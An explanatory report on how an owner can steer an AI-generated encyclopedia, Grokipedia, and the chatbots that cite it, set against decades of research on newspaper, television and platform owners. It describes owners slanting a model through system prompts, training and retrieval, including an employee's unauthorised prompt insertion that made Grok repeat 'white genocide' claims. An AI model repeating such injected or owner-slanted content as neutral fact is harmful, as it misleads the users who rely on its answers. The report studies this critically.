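# Owner influence over AI-generated reference works and the AI systems that draw on them

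## What is an AI-generated reference work, and who controls it?

An AI-generated reference work is an encyclopedia or similar source whose entries are written and revised by a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Given some text, a language model produces a plausible continuation. The clearest current example is Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, launched in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia. Its entries come from Grok, the model that also answers questions on Musk's social network, X. People set Grok up, instruct it and send it corrections, but they do not write the encyclopedia in the ordinary sense. This gives the owner unusual influence, because a decision about one model can affect millions of entries at once. The owner here means whoever has the final say over the company through shares, votes or office.

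One example shows how an owner's objection to an answer might affect another company's chatbot. In June 2025 a user on X asked Grok whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016. Grok answered that right-wing violence had been "more frequent and deadly". Musk replied that this was "objectively false" and that Grok was "parroting legacy media", as The Independent reported, adding: "Working on it." Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) says the original answer was correct and had been since at least 2001. By 6 July xAI had changed Grok's standing instructions to call for "politically incorrect" answers. When New York Times reporters asked the question again under those instructions, Grok named the left as the more violent side. The Decoder's summary of their work, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s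 answers*, describes several such adjustments. Grok also writes Grokipedia, so a change to Grok can change an entry. ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode both cite Grokipedia, according to *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026).

These links come from separate episodes. Grokipedia did not yet exist when xAI rewrote those instructions in July 2025, and no published account traces a single complaint by Musk from X, through an altered entry, into a rival's chatbot. The link from altered model to altered entry is the weakest because it is inferred from how the system works, not from a recorded case.

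### How a language model is made and instructed

A company can influence what a model writes in four main ways. It chooses the texts the model learns from, trains the model further to answer in a certain way, gives it standing instructions, and decides which pages it can look up.

Training begins with a very large collection of text, the training corpus. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, a document that accompanied a new version of the model behind ChatGPT, lists public material from the internet, material from partners, and material that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. Software splits the text into fragments, each a few letters or a short word. At every point in a text, the model assigns a probability to each fragment that might come next. Training adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next,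 by lowering the average of −log *p*, where *p* is that probability. After enough training, the model can continue almost any text and has absorbed much of what the corpus contains, including its errors and leanings. It can therefore answer a question about political violence without anyone having written an answer for it.

A model at this stage continues text but does not reliably answer questions, which post-training corrects. Staff or contractors write example answers, or compare two answers and mark the better one, and further training makes the model more likely to give the preferred kind of answer. The company chooses the examples and the grading standard, so post-training is a natural place to decide how the model handles disputed subjects.

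Changing the system prompt is easier than retraining the model. The prompt is a block of text that the company places before every user's question, and the model generates its answer as a continuation of both. Because the model's internal numbers stay the same, an engineer can change its behaviour in minutes and change it back the same afternoon. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 xAI's new prompt told Grok to assume that some information from the media is biased, and that users complained of a turn to the right. In a New York Times test summarised by The Decoder, reporters asked Grok 41 political questions under successive prompts. By 11 July, the answers had moved right on more than half of them. Answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left, so a prompt evidently does not undo all the effects of training. A version of Grok for businesses, without these instructions, gave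 much more neutral answers. When Grok praised Hitler that same month, the fact-checking site PolitiFact likewise pointed to the training material and the instructions.

Retrieval means searching for pages when a user asks a question and giving them to the model with the question, so a chatbot can discuss yesterday's news even though its training ended months ago. The search results can greatly affect the answer. When reporters at the news agency AFP asked Grok 4 whether humans should colonise Mars, it first looked up Musk's latest posts on the subject and then gave Musk's opinion as its main response, according to an AFP story carried by SpaceDaily. Jeremy Howard, an Australian entrepreneur and researcher, saw it consult Musk's posts before answering a question about Israel and Palestine.

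An encyclopedia can therefore enter another company's AI system (a downstream system) in two ways. The system may be trained on the encyclopedia's pages, in which case their influence isn't visible in any particular answer. Or the system may retrieve the pages, in which case it usually gives a citation that a reader can check.

### Grokipedia's origin and size

In September 2025, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, complained to Musk on stage at a podcast conference that Wikipedia was biased, and suggested publishing Grok's store of knowledge as "Grokipedia". Musk announced the site at the end of that month. It opened on 27 October with 885,279 entries (Tuquero, 2025, *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia*). By mid-January it had more than 5.6 million, an average of nearly 60,000 new entries a day, and by August 2026 its landing page advertised over six million, more than any editorial staff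 could have read in that time. English Wikipedia took more than two decades to reach its current total of about seven million articles.

Much of this text is derived from Wikipedia. Musk said on a podcast four days after the launch that his team had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify and delete", drawing on whatever else was public on the internet. Wikipedia's licence permits copying if the copier gives credit and passes on the same permissions. Tuquero found that the entry for "Monday" was a 96% match with Wikipedia's, but without the 22 references. *What did Elon change?* (2025), a more systematic comparison, also concluded that much of Grokipedia is highly derivative of Wikipedia, including entries that do not carry the licence notice, though Grokipedia's articles are much longer and their sources differ greatly. The publication Indicator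 also analysed the site and found that over half the entries largely emulate Wikipedia, while a smaller portion, often on more sensitive topics, departs from it considerably. An average over the whole site is therefore a poor guide to the entries that people argue over.

Version 0.2 followed in November 2025, and version 0.3 on 30 September 2026, just after xAI ended a months-long halt in editing. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026) that version 0.3 added a new logo, a home page with featured and most-read entries, and a better display of recent edits, but that the body of the articles looked much the same.

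In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Bill Adair (2026), who founded PolitiFact and teaches journalism at Duke University, describes two Grokipedia entries about himself. One credits him with the 19 years that another Bill Adair spent in minor league baseball. The other runs to 5,600 words and contains 32 errors by his count, while Wikipedia's article on him has 700 words and no errors. He also thinks that Grokipedia finds material Wikipedia lacks and can add balance to articles that need it. Wikipedia's article on him, for example, includes no criticism of his work. Nobody at xAI stood to gain from the baseball error. Language models make many mistakes unprompted, so an error in an entry is not in itself a sign of slant, the systematic lean in coverage, wording or sources that an owner might want.

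### Who controls it, and what the dispute is about

xAI created Grokipedia and still runs it, now under the name SpaceXAI, having become part of the rocket company SpaceX in February 2026. Musk founded both. At the launch Paoli (2025), in *Elon Musk’s ‘Grokipedia’ cites Wikipedia as a source*, described him as xAI's primary owner, and he is chief executive of SpaceX. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, so there are now outside shareholders with an interest in what he does, though their power to restrain him depends on who holds the votes. Inside the encyclopedia there is no second centre of authority. Registered readers may suggest a change, and Grok reviews the suggestion. Kate Klonick, discussing the site with Renée DiResta on a Lawfare podcast, offered a comparison that makes the arrangement plain: it is as though ChatGPT had an encyclopedia that it filled and edited by itself.

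Musk says the purpose is to correct Wikipedia, which he believes has a left-wing bias and has called an "extension of mainstream media propaganda". Under his plan, Grok would check Wikipedia's articles against the rest of the internet, fix mistakes and "add a lot more context", and the result would surpass Wikipedia "by several orders of magnitude in breadth, depth and accuracy". Months earlier, while complaining about Grok's answers, he had spoken of using it to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge". On this view, the changes correct Wikipedia's bias, and readers who object to them have mistaken that bias for neutrality.

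Critics object to both Grokipedia's content and the way it is produced. A writer in The Atlantic, whom Indicator quotes, calls it "the next step in Musk's propaganda machine", and Indicator itself is concerned about the sensitive entries that Grok has rewritten to favour a particular narrative. The complaint about how Grokipedia is produced would apply even if every entry were fair. Selena Deckelmann of the Wikimedia Foundation, which operates Wikipedia, told Tuquero that Grokipedia takes the work of thousands of volunteers and passes it through "opaque and unaccountable algorithms".

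Wikipedia and Grokipedia differ in how they introduce George Floyd, the Black man whom a Minneapolis police officer murdered in 2020. Wikipedia's introduction concentrates on the murder and the protests after it. Grokipedia's emphasises Floyd's criminal record, riots and property damage, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk launches ‘anti-woke’ online encyclopedia powered by AI* (2025). Critics will see this as slanted, and Musk's supporters will see it as a correction. Comparing the two texts shows how far Grokipedia departs from Wikipedia, but deciding which one is slanted requires some further standard. The comparison also doesn't show whether anybody at xAI asked for that framing.

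Wikipedia distributes control differently. The Wikimedia Foundation, a nonprofit, runs the site, but hundreds of thousands of volunteers write the articles under policies they largely develop themselves. Anyone can edit an article directly. A public history records each change, editors argue on public talk pages, and some volunteers have extra powers to deal with bad behaviour. Conflict-of-interest rules keep people from editing their own biographies, which is why Adair has not edited his. This arrangement does not guarantee neutrality. Wikipedia's editors regard certain right-wing outlets as unreliable, although the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) points out that they regularly cite many other right-wing outlets and judge left-wing newspapers by the same principles. But a manipulator would have to get past more people at Wikipedia than at xAI. If the Foundation's leaders wanted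 to slant an article, they would have to do it in front of volunteers who could reverse the edit, whereas xAI's leaders would only need to alter the model.

### Three separate questions

In arguments about Grokipedia, people often conflate three questions that need different kinds of evidence: whether an owner can shape its content, whether this owner has done so, and whether the content reaches anyone.

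Whether an owner can influence an AI-generated reference work depends on who may change its data, instructions and sources, and who could stop them. There is little doubt that Grok's owner can influence its output. The Decoder reports that in May 2025 one employee acting alone inserted a passage about "white genocide" in South Africa into the system prompt, and Grok repeated the theme in public until xAI disabled it. The owner could presumably make such a change easily, since an employee made one without permission.

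It is harder to establish whether Musk *has* done this, and the answer may differ between the chatbot and the encyclopedia. The evidence about the chatbot is fairly direct. When Grok answered that the greatest threat to Western civilization was misinformation and disinformation, Musk promised to "fix that by morning". The new answer was low fertility rates, a long-standing worry of his, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). An encyclopedia entry that agrees with Musk is weaker evidence. He may have wanted it that way, but the pages Grok retrieved may also have favored his view, or the model may have made a mistake, and an investigator needs a way to tell these explanations apart.

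Grokipedia's *reach* includes both people who visit the site and people who see its text only through downstream systems. DiResta and Robertson report that Similarweb, a company that estimates web traffic, put Grokipedia's visits at 6.7 million in June 2026. Whether a visit or citation spreads Musk's views depends on the entry. A chatbot that cites Grokipedia on the days of the week is probably passing on Wikipedia's text and spreads none of his views. Even when an entry is slanted, a visit or citation shows only that someone had the chance to read it. Experiments on readers are needed to find out whether it changed their beliefs.

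## Do media owners change what their outlets say?

Grokipedia is little more than a year old, but opinionated people have owned newspapers and broadcasters for generations. Researchers have counted phrases, front pages and talk-show guests to measure how much these owners change what their outlets say. The estimates range from almost no effect across several hundred American dailies to a tripling of the radical right's airtime on one French news channel. Owners who influence coverage lose readers or staff, and they differ in how much of that loss they will accept.

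### Buying silence

The economic theory starts with pressure from outside the outlet, from a government that wants to keep bad news out of the press. Media capture means a government or private interest gaining control of news outlets and using them for its own ends. *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (Besley and Prat, 2006) presents a simple model of how a politician might do this by paying outlets instead of censoring them.

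The politician in the model wants a second term. She is either good or bad at the job, and voters can't yet tell which, because the results of a war or a road-building programme take years to appear. There are *n* news outlets, each with its own publisher. If she is bad, then with some probability *q* every outlet obtains proof of it. Publishers can print only what they can prove, so the one thing she can usefully buy is silence. She makes each publisher a private offer, the publishers accept or refuse, and the voters go by what they read. A single published story is enough to inform them all. The outcome depends on *n* and on these quantities:

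- *a* is the revenue the story would bring to an outlet that had it alone. If *m* outlets publish, they split the audience and each earns *a*/*m*.
- *r* is what a second term is worth to the politician.
- τ (tau) is the transaction cost, meaning the amount she must spend to put one dollar's worth of benefit in a publisher's hands.

It might seem that she need only make up what each publisher would lose by keeping quiet, which is *a*/*n* if they would all have printed the story. But she wastes her money unless everyone keeps quiet, and a publisher who expects the others to do so can refuse, print the story alone and collect the whole of *a*. She must therefore give every one of them *a*, as if each were a monopolist. That costs her τ*a* per outlet and *n*τ*a* altogether, and she will pay only if a second term is worth at least as much. So she captures the press when

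*n* ≤ *r* / (τ*a*)

and otherwise every outlet prints what it knows.

Suppose that an exclusive is worth $10 million to a publisher, that she must spend $2 to deliver $1, and that a second term is worth $90 million to her. Each publisher's silence then costs her $20 million. Silencing four publishers costs $80 million, so she pays. Silencing five would cost $100 million, so she pays nobody and the story comes out. The fifth publisher protects voters because each publisher hopes for an exclusive and must be paid what one is worth. If she had to replace only the revenue that each publisher would really have earned, the total would be $20 million for four outlets or fifty, and adding publishers would not protect voters.

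So *n* has to count independent publishers. If one person owned all five outlets, they would not compete to break the story, and by the same arithmetic the owner would accept $20 million to keep all five silent. By this count, an encyclopedia whose six million entries all come from one company's model is a single publisher.

Ownership also affects τ, the difficulty a government has in rewarding an outlet for favourable coverage. Besley and Prat expect it to be lowest for state media, unless they have a governance structure like the BBC's, and highest for private companies with many shareholders. A government can more easily reward an owner with other businesses, because it can use ordinary policy. Until 2003 the Fiat group controlled two of Italy's top three national newspapers, and at various times Italian governments restricted Asian car imports, subsidised new cars and invested heavily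 in roads. These policies don't prove there was a bargain, but they show how a government could reward an owner without anything resembling a bribe. In Peru under Alberto Fujimori, the intelligence chief Vladimiro Montesinos paid bribes and kept records of them. His payments to the media were about a hundred times larger than those to judges and politicians.

Besley and Prat's model predicts that politicians who have captured the press will stay in office longer. Across 88 countries, they found that the chief executive had served an average of 12.4 years where the state held at least 30% of the newspaper market, and 5.2 years elsewhere. The averages were 10.8 years where ownership was concentrated and 5.3 where it was not. They warn against reading these figures as cause and effect. Long tenure could itself lead to state ownership, since it gives a ruler more time to acquire newspapers.

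Publishers in this model care only about money, and the pressure on them comes from outside. Musk's critics worry instead about an owner who wants to spread his own views. Such an owner doesn't need to bribe anyone, but he loses readers who go elsewhere, so how far he can go depends on how much readers mind.

### American newspapers and their readers

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, measured the political slant of newspapers by their language. They picked out 1,000 phrases that one party used much more than the other in the 2005 record of speeches in Congress. Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. A newspaper scores as right-leaning if the phrases on its news pages resemble those of a Republican in Congress. The index ranks newspapers against each other by slant and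 does not measure their accuracy.

They scored the political slant of 429 daily newspapers and matched the scores to circulation figures by ZIP code. Within the same metropolitan area, right-leaning papers sold better in ZIP codes where a larger share of political donors gave to Republicans. From this they estimated that a publisher who moved a paper's slant one standard deviation away from the most profitable point would lose about 18% of variable profit. The standard error is ten percentage points, so the true loss could be much smaller or much larger. The average paper's slant was close to the most profitable point.

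Gentzkow and Shapiro found that readers' politics accounted for 22% of the variance in slant among newspapers in the same state. The owner's identity accounted for 4%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The correlation in slant between newspapers with the same owner was 0.29 in the raw data, but it fell to 0.09 after they allowed for the state and the local vote, because chains tend to buy newspapers in neighbouring and politically similar places. Political donations by the owning companies and their executives did not predict slant.

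The 22% might partly reflect newspapers' influence on their readers' politics. To test this, the researchers used local church attendance, which predicts how people vote but which a newspaper is unlikely to change. The estimated effect of readers on slant was almost the same. The researchers also estimate that about 63% of the index's variation is measurement error, so readers' politics probably explain more than half of the real differences between papers. With the same correction, the owners' share would still be only about a tenth.

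### What happened after takeovers

To measure an owner's influence, researchers compare an outlet's content before and after a sale, then subtract the change over the same period at an outlet that kept its owner. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes changes caused by news events, such as an approaching election. Researchers use it because comparing many newspapers in a single year cannot show what one owner did.

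Archer and Clinton (2017), in *Changing Owners, Changing Content*, compared the Wall Street Journal with the New York Times before and after Rupert Murdoch bought the Journal in August 2007. Six coders read both papers' front-page stories and unsigned editorials for every weekday of 2007 and 2008, and for three months of 2004. After the sale, political stories rose from 30% to 47% of the Journal's front page and from 60% to 67% of the Times's. The gap between the papers shrank by about 10 percentage points, or 15 after adjusting for the time of year. The political share of the Journal's editorials did not change relative to the Times's, but about four-fifths of editorials at both papers were already political, which left little room for an increase.

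Although 2008 was an election year, the result held when Archer and Clinton left out every story about candidates or campaigns. In the months they sampled from the 2004 election year, the Journal's figure had been only 39%. They also sampled one week a month at two other national papers. Political coverage rose by 3 points at USA Today and 2 at the Washington Post, compared with 21 at the Journal.

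Pew Research Center's *So, Just How Different Is Rupert Murdoch's New Wall Street?* (2008) found that politics and the presidential campaign rose from 5% to 18% of the Journal's front-page space after Murdoch took over, while coverage of corporate America fell from 30% to 14%. The three months that Pew counted as Murdoch's included the early primaries, which must account for part of the rise in political coverage.

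Both counts measure the amount of politics in the paper, not whether the coverage leaned further right. They also can't establish Murdoch's motive. He may have preferred political news, or he may have thought it would sell, and the Journal's circulation did hold steady into 2008 while the Times lost 3.6%.

Most research on owners of American television stations concerns one company, the Sinclair Broadcast Group, according to *Media Consolidation* (Martin, Mastrorocco and Ornaghi, 2026). Sinclair has a conservative reputation and requires all its stations to run segments it produces centrally. In September 2017 it took over the stations of the Bonten Media Group, and researchers compared transcripts of their newscasts with those of rival stations in the same markets. The share of airtime given to national politics rose by about three percentage points, or roughly a quarter, while the share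 given to local politics fell by about one and a half points. The language of the national political coverage, scored by a method like Gentzkow and Shapiro's, moved to the right by about one standard deviation of the differences between local stations. The audience fell by about 600 households from a typical 25,000, too small a drop to distinguish from no change.

A rightward move that gains no viewers seems to reflect the owner's preference. Some of the change may have been meant to save money, however, since taping one segment and showing it in dozens of cities is cheaper than sending reporters to each city's council. The newly bought stations also spent more time on the scandals around President Trump, which a purely partisan owner would have played down.

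Thrift is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because purchases by other large station groups did not have the same effect. Martin and colleagues compared purchases by the three biggest groups, Sinclair, Nexstar and Gray, which together own 40% of the American stations that produce news. After Sinclair bought a station, mentions of local places fell by about 10%, and coverage of local politicians also fell. After Nexstar bought one, both rose by similar amounts. Gray's purchases had no significant effect. Advertising during local newscasts increased by 6.3% after Sinclair's purchases and by 3.9% after Nexstar's. The three companies are similar in size and structure, so size cannot explain why Sinclair's stations covered less local news.

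Owners with no known political agenda can change what their outlets cover in a similar way. Ewing (2025), in *Changes in the News Industry and its Impact on Local News Production*, finds that newspapers bought by investment firms covered local politics less and national politics and sport more.

The largest measured shift in political slant comes from France, where the businessman Vincent Bolloré took over the Canal+ television group in 2015. *Hosting Media Bias* (Cagé, Hengel and colleagues, 2022) examined guests on French television and radio from 2002 to 2020. On CNews, the group's news channel, guests from the radical right had 7.4% of the airtime in 2013–14 and nearly 15 percentage points more by 2019–20. The University of Mannheim's *After Takeover, French TV Channels Broadcast 50% More Far-Right Opinions* puts the increase across the acquired channels at 50%, and reports that the figure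 doubles, relative to other channels, if activists and commentators are included. French regulators monitor politicians' speaking time but not commentators', so a channel can change its politics considerably without the official count showing it.

*Political Bias in the Media* (Cagé, Hengel and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the 2022 work, examines whether journalists or their employers decide who gets airtime. It follows thousands of journalists who moved from one outlet to another. If the share of time a presenter gives each political group changes with the job, the employer is probably deciding it; if not, the presenter probably is. Outlet-level decisions accounted for three-quarters of the differences in political coverage. The 2022 version stressed that journalists slant content themselves, but in the newer estimates their preferences play only a minor part.

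### When the news is about the owner's business

An owner with no political cause may still care about a particular law. The Telecommunications Act of 1996, among other things, loosened the limits on how many television stations a company could own. *Corporate ownership and news bias* (Gilens and Hertzman, 2000) compared coverage of this provision in newspapers whose parent companies stood to gain from it with coverage in other newspapers. According to Gentzkow and Shapiro's summary, the newspapers whose parent companies stood to gain covered the act more favourably.

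The same act gave existing broadcasters free use of airwaves worth between $11 billion and $70 billion, which opponents called a giveaway. Snider and Page, in *Does Media Ownership Affect Media Stands?*, conclude that owners' economic interests affected how their outlets covered the measure. They advise caution in generalising, because owners seldom have so much money at stake in one story. Comparing papers by parent company also has a weakness, because papers whose owners have television stations may differ from the rest in other ways, such as size or location. A study of a single takeover would hold those factors constant.

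Still, these are the stories where one would expect an owner to interfere, because the company has a lot to gain and few readers will cancel a subscription over coverage of station ownership rules.

### Why the estimates differ

Gentzkow and Shapiro's result doesn't rule out a few very heavy-handed owners, because they could account for only a small share of the variance in slant. If the owners of 20 out of 429 newspapers each pushed their paper one standard deviation to the right and the others left theirs alone, owners would account for about 4% of the variance (0.047 × 0.953 ≈ 0.045), which matches the published estimate. This is only an illustration, since the estimate fits equally well with no owner effect at all. Gentzkow and Shapiro also looked at three changes of ownership between 2000 and 2005, and saw no clear movement towards the slant of the new owner's other papers. However,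 their sample leaves out four national newspapers that have no local market, including the Wall Street Journal.

The takeover studies have the opposite bias. Researchers study Murdoch, Sinclair and Bolloré because those owners were already notorious, so their behavior is a poor guide to what a typical buyer does. Nexstar's record, for example, shows that big station groups do not always cut local news, though research on Sinclair alone might have suggested that they do.

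Owners' motives explain another part of the disagreement. An owner who wants profit will generally give readers the politics they like, whereas one who wants influence will accept a loss to get it. The profit-seeking owner's outlet will therefore match its readers' slant, and the owner's influence will show elsewhere, in the number of advertisements or local reporters. It is often hard to tell from outside which motive an owner has, as with Murdoch's front pages, and some owners surely have both.

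An index that averages a year of political coverage will hardly register a slanted account of one telecommunications law. Gentzkow and Shapiro say that owners may have significant influence where their interests are especially strong. They add that their finding may not apply in countries with weaker press freedom or more state ownership, and cite Silvio Berlusconi's influence on the Italian media as an example. Coverage of the 1996 telecommunications law is probably a better precedent for Grokipedia than the average American daily's overall political coverage. Musk has companies in several regulated industries and well-known opinions on a limited range of subjects, and entries on those subjects are a tiny fraction of Grokipedia's six million.

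### What held owners back

Paying readers did most to restrain the owners of American dailies. A publisher who expects to lose 18% of variable profit has a good reason to keep private opinions out of the news pages. But the risk of losing money restrains an owner only if the audience notices a change and minds it. Television viewers hardly reacted when Sinclair and Nexstar changed their stations' local coverage in opposite directions. Martin and colleagues can rule out a fall of more than about 2.7% in the audience of the stations Sinclair bought, and the small gain at Nexstar's stations was not distinguishable from Sinclair's result. A local newscast also carries weather, crime and sport, so someone who dislikes its politics has other reasons to keep watching.

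Rival outlets help in a different way, by giving audiences other sources of news. American regulations generally prevent one company from owning more than one of the four leading stations in a market. Sinclair still changed its own newscasts, but the other stations continued as before. Martin and colleagues think this is why they detected no overall effect on what local people knew about their members of Congress. Most local newspapers have at most one competitor, so their readers have little of this protection. However, Besley and Prat acknowledge that extra outlets can increase bias in models where readers want their beliefs confirmed or reporters have an ideology.

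Staff restrain owners less than one might hope. Gentzkow and Shapiro put the pay of reporters and editors at roughly 10% of a newspaper's variable profit. If the staff's politics differ from the readers' by one standard deviation, the publisher earns 18% more variable profit by siding with the readers. The publisher would therefore give in to the staff only if replacements willing to write what readers want had to be paid 180% more, which is implausible because journalists readily move around the country. The calculation is about a publisher who sides with readers, but it also suggests that an owner with a cause could hire a compliant newsroom cheaply.

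The French evidence is consistent with this. After the takeover, many journalists left, and most who stayed adapted to the new editorial line. Using salary data, Cagé and colleagues found that this compliance cost the new owner almost nothing, which they attribute to journalists' weak bargaining position in an industry in crisis. Presenters were more likely to leave channels that had been further left before the sale, so their resignations helped move those channels to the right. Grokipedia has no staff of writers who could refuse an instruction or resign over it, so any resistance inside the company would have to come from the people who build and instruct the model.

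## How have owners and governments bent newspapers, platforms and encyclopedias?

Studies of takeovers can show that coverage changed after a sale, but they seldom show how the owner caused the change. The evidence for that comes from cases in which somebody resigned, kept a diary or leaked documents. These cases involve five main methods. An owner can give a direct order, or appoint editors who already agree and let them decide what to publish. Staff can guess what the owner wants and act on it. An outlet can omit a subject, which gives readers nothing to object to. On a social network, where users write the posts, the owner can change the ranking, which determines what people see first.

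### Orders from the owner

On 11 October 2024 Patrick Soon-Shiong, the pharmaceuticals billionaire who owns the Los Angeles Times, informed its editorial board that the paper would not endorse a presidential candidate. The board had intended to endorse Kamala Harris. Mariel Garza, the editorials editor, learned of the decision from the paper's top editor. Readers learned of it eleven days later from another outlet, Semafor, and Garza resigned the next day, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Los Angeles Times editorials editor resigns after owner blocks presidential endorsement* (2024).

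Soon-Shiong said he had offered the board the chance to write a factual analysis of both candidates' policies, good and bad, and that the board "chose to remain silent". Garza replied that she had received no such request, and that such an analysis isn't an endorsement anyway. In 2020, Soon-Shiong had also stopped the board from endorsing Elizabeth Warren in the Democratic primary. Sewell Chan, who wrote the CJR account and had run the paper's editorial page, accepts that the owner ultimately sets the editorial direction, but objects that Soon-Shiong explained himself poorly, which let Trump's campaign present the paper's silence as a verdict on Harris. Garza feared that readers would now wonder whether each later endorsement came from journalists' research or "through decree by the owner".

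The same month, Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, stopped the Washington Post from endorsing Harris. Berger (2024), in *Jeff Bezos defends blocking Washington Post from endorsing a candidate*, reported that he then defended the decision in an opinion article in the Post. In a passage that The Daily Signal quoted, he argued that endorsements change no votes and "create a perception of bias".

Four months later Bezos announced that the opinion pages would write every day in support of "personal liberties and free markets" and leave opposing views "to be published by others", according to the note in TheWrap's *Washington Post Opinion Editor Quits as Jeff Bezos Sets New Focus*. Poynter's *At this point, you have to ask* reported that he thought these viewpoints were "underserved" in the current market of ideas. David Shipley, the opinion editor, tried to change his mind and then resigned. Shipley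 argued, among other things, that the Wall Street Journal's opinion pages had followed a similar policy for decades, according to WBHM's *Jeff Bezos’ revamp of ‘Washington Post’ opinions leads editor to quit*. That weakens the claim that such views lacked an outlet, though it also means that Bezos was doing nothing unusual for an American newspaper. A columnist quoted in Common Dreams' *WaPo Opinion Editor Resigns After Bezos Orders Focus on Defending 'Free Markets'* said Bezos wanted "a megaphone and a political tool" to benefit his own businesses.

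The two decisions are hard to reconcile if the aim was to look unbiased, though a defender could say that supporting a principle is less partisan than supporting a candidate. According to CJR, Soon-Shiong welcomed Bezos "to the club" and wrote that their papers could break the "echo chamber". Both men's orders applied to opinion pages, where owners have traditionally had the most say. Neither case shows that they altered news reports.

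### Editors who already agree

Rupert Murdoch supported the American-led invasion of Iraq in March 2003, and so did almost all of his English-language news outlets. He played down his part in their position, saying he no longer had time to give his editors daily instructions. The British media commentator Roy Greenslade sardonically attributed the agreement to Murdoch's "unerring ability to choose editors across the world who think just like him", a remark Rampton quoted on the website PR Watch.

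Most British national newspapers backed the war, as Press Gazette points out, so a pro-war editorial in any one of Murdoch's papers is weak evidence of his influence. The unanimity among his papers is stronger evidence. If four in five editors would have backed the war on their own, twenty editors deciding independently would all have done so only about once in a hundred times (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.01). The real chance of unanimity was higher because editors in one country influence each other and serve similar readers, though papers in Britain, Australia, New Zealand and the United States had less in common. Even so, we can't tell from unanimity alone whether an owner gave orders or hired people he agreed with.

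Paul Dacre, who edited the rival Daily Mail, had "no doubt" that the line came from Murdoch himself. The diaries of Alastair Campbell, Tony Blair's communications director, are better evidence. They record a call from Murdoch to Blair on 11 March 2003 in which, by Press Gazette's account, Murdoch urged Blair not to delay and assured him of the support of Murdoch's British papers. Murdoch evidently expected to decide what his papers would print, or at least knew his editors well enough to predict it. But Campbell (2012), in *Murdoch’s phone call on Iraq … a little contextualisation*, agreed with Murdoch's company that the diaries contain no evidence he was pressing Blair on behalf of the American Republicans.

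Robert Thomson edited The Times of London during this period. *Rewriting war history*, in the Otago Daily Times, cites The Independent's judgment that he "swung The Times behind the war", and notes that he later became chief executive of Murdoch's News Corp. An ambitious editor elsewhere in the company might conclude that supporting Murdoch's position helps a career, even if Thomson was promoted entirely for his other abilities.

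The hardest of the five methods to prove is staff guessing what an owner wants and acting on it. In January 2025 the Washington Post rejected a cartoon by Ann Telnaes that mocked the paper's owner, Jeff Bezos, and other magnates for courting Trump, and she quit. A month later the paper cancelled a planned "Fire Elon" advertisement. Bezos may have had no part in either decision. Editors reject cartoons for many reasons, and outsiders can't tell whether a decision was made to please the owner.

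### Changing what users see first

Ranking on X, which still went by the name Twitter in early 2023, works in two steps. For each of about 1,500 candidate posts, a model predicts the probability that the user will like it, reply to it, and so on. The platform then multiplies each probability *p* by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

The probabilities are forecasts, but the platform chooses the weights according to how much it values each reaction, and *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) notes that it can easily change them. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, cite 2023 documentation in which a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. Counting only those two reactions, with a like worth 1 point, a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply would score 0.10 + 0.27 = 0.37. If an engineer multiplied that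 score by 1,000, the post would score 370, compared with 28 for a post the user was certain to like and reply to.

In February 2023, Twitter's engineers boosted Musk's posts by a factor of 1,000, according to Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*. His post about the Super Bowl had drawn 9.1 million views, while President Biden's had drawn nearly 29 million. About 80 people worked on the problem, and Musk's deputies told engineers that they would lose their jobs if they didn't fix it. The new code also let his posts bypass the rules that keep one account from flooding the feed. Some engineers thought there was a real fault, because internal estimates suggested that his posts appeared only about half as often as they should, but correcting that would have required a factor of only about two.

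Platformer relied on unnamed employees and internal documents. Musk called the article "bogus" and blamed a "disgruntled employee" (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a 'disgruntled employee'*), but outside measurements support much of the story. In *Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse*, Gravino, Lo Sardo and Brugnoli (2024) found that between 13 and 16 February, views of Musk's posts rose to about four standard deviations above their level in the first week of the month, while views of Biden's posts did not. People who saw Musk's posts were as likely to like them as before, so he had not simply started writing more appealing posts.

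Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, used feeds from 806 Americans, collected between 11 and 27 February, with ranked and chronological versions captured at the same moment. In a politically balanced group of 376 users, Musk appeared in 94 users' chronological feeds and 179 users' ranked feeds, while the president's account appeared in 74 and 68. Accounts that Musk had replied to or reposted also did better in the ranked feed. After the researchers controlled for this, verification and how people posted, right-leaning accounts had no further advantage. Ranked feeds are based on what users enjoy, and these users followed Musk more than any other account, so ordinary ranking may explain part of his gain. Still, the leaks and the two sets of measurements together make a strong case that Twitter deliberately boosted him. Platformer's sources are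 the only evidence for the exact multiplier and the threats.

The evidence about July 2024 is much weaker. Musk endorsed Donald Trump on 13 July, shortly after a gunman tried to kill Trump. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) compared Musk's account with those of other prominent political figures from January to October. After mid-July, views of his posts rose by 138%, compared with 57% for the others. Reposts rose by 238%, compared with 152%, and likes by 186%, compared with 130%. Iyer (2024) explains in *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* that the researchers first used a statistical test to find the date of the jump, and then a difference-in-differences comparison with the other accounts.

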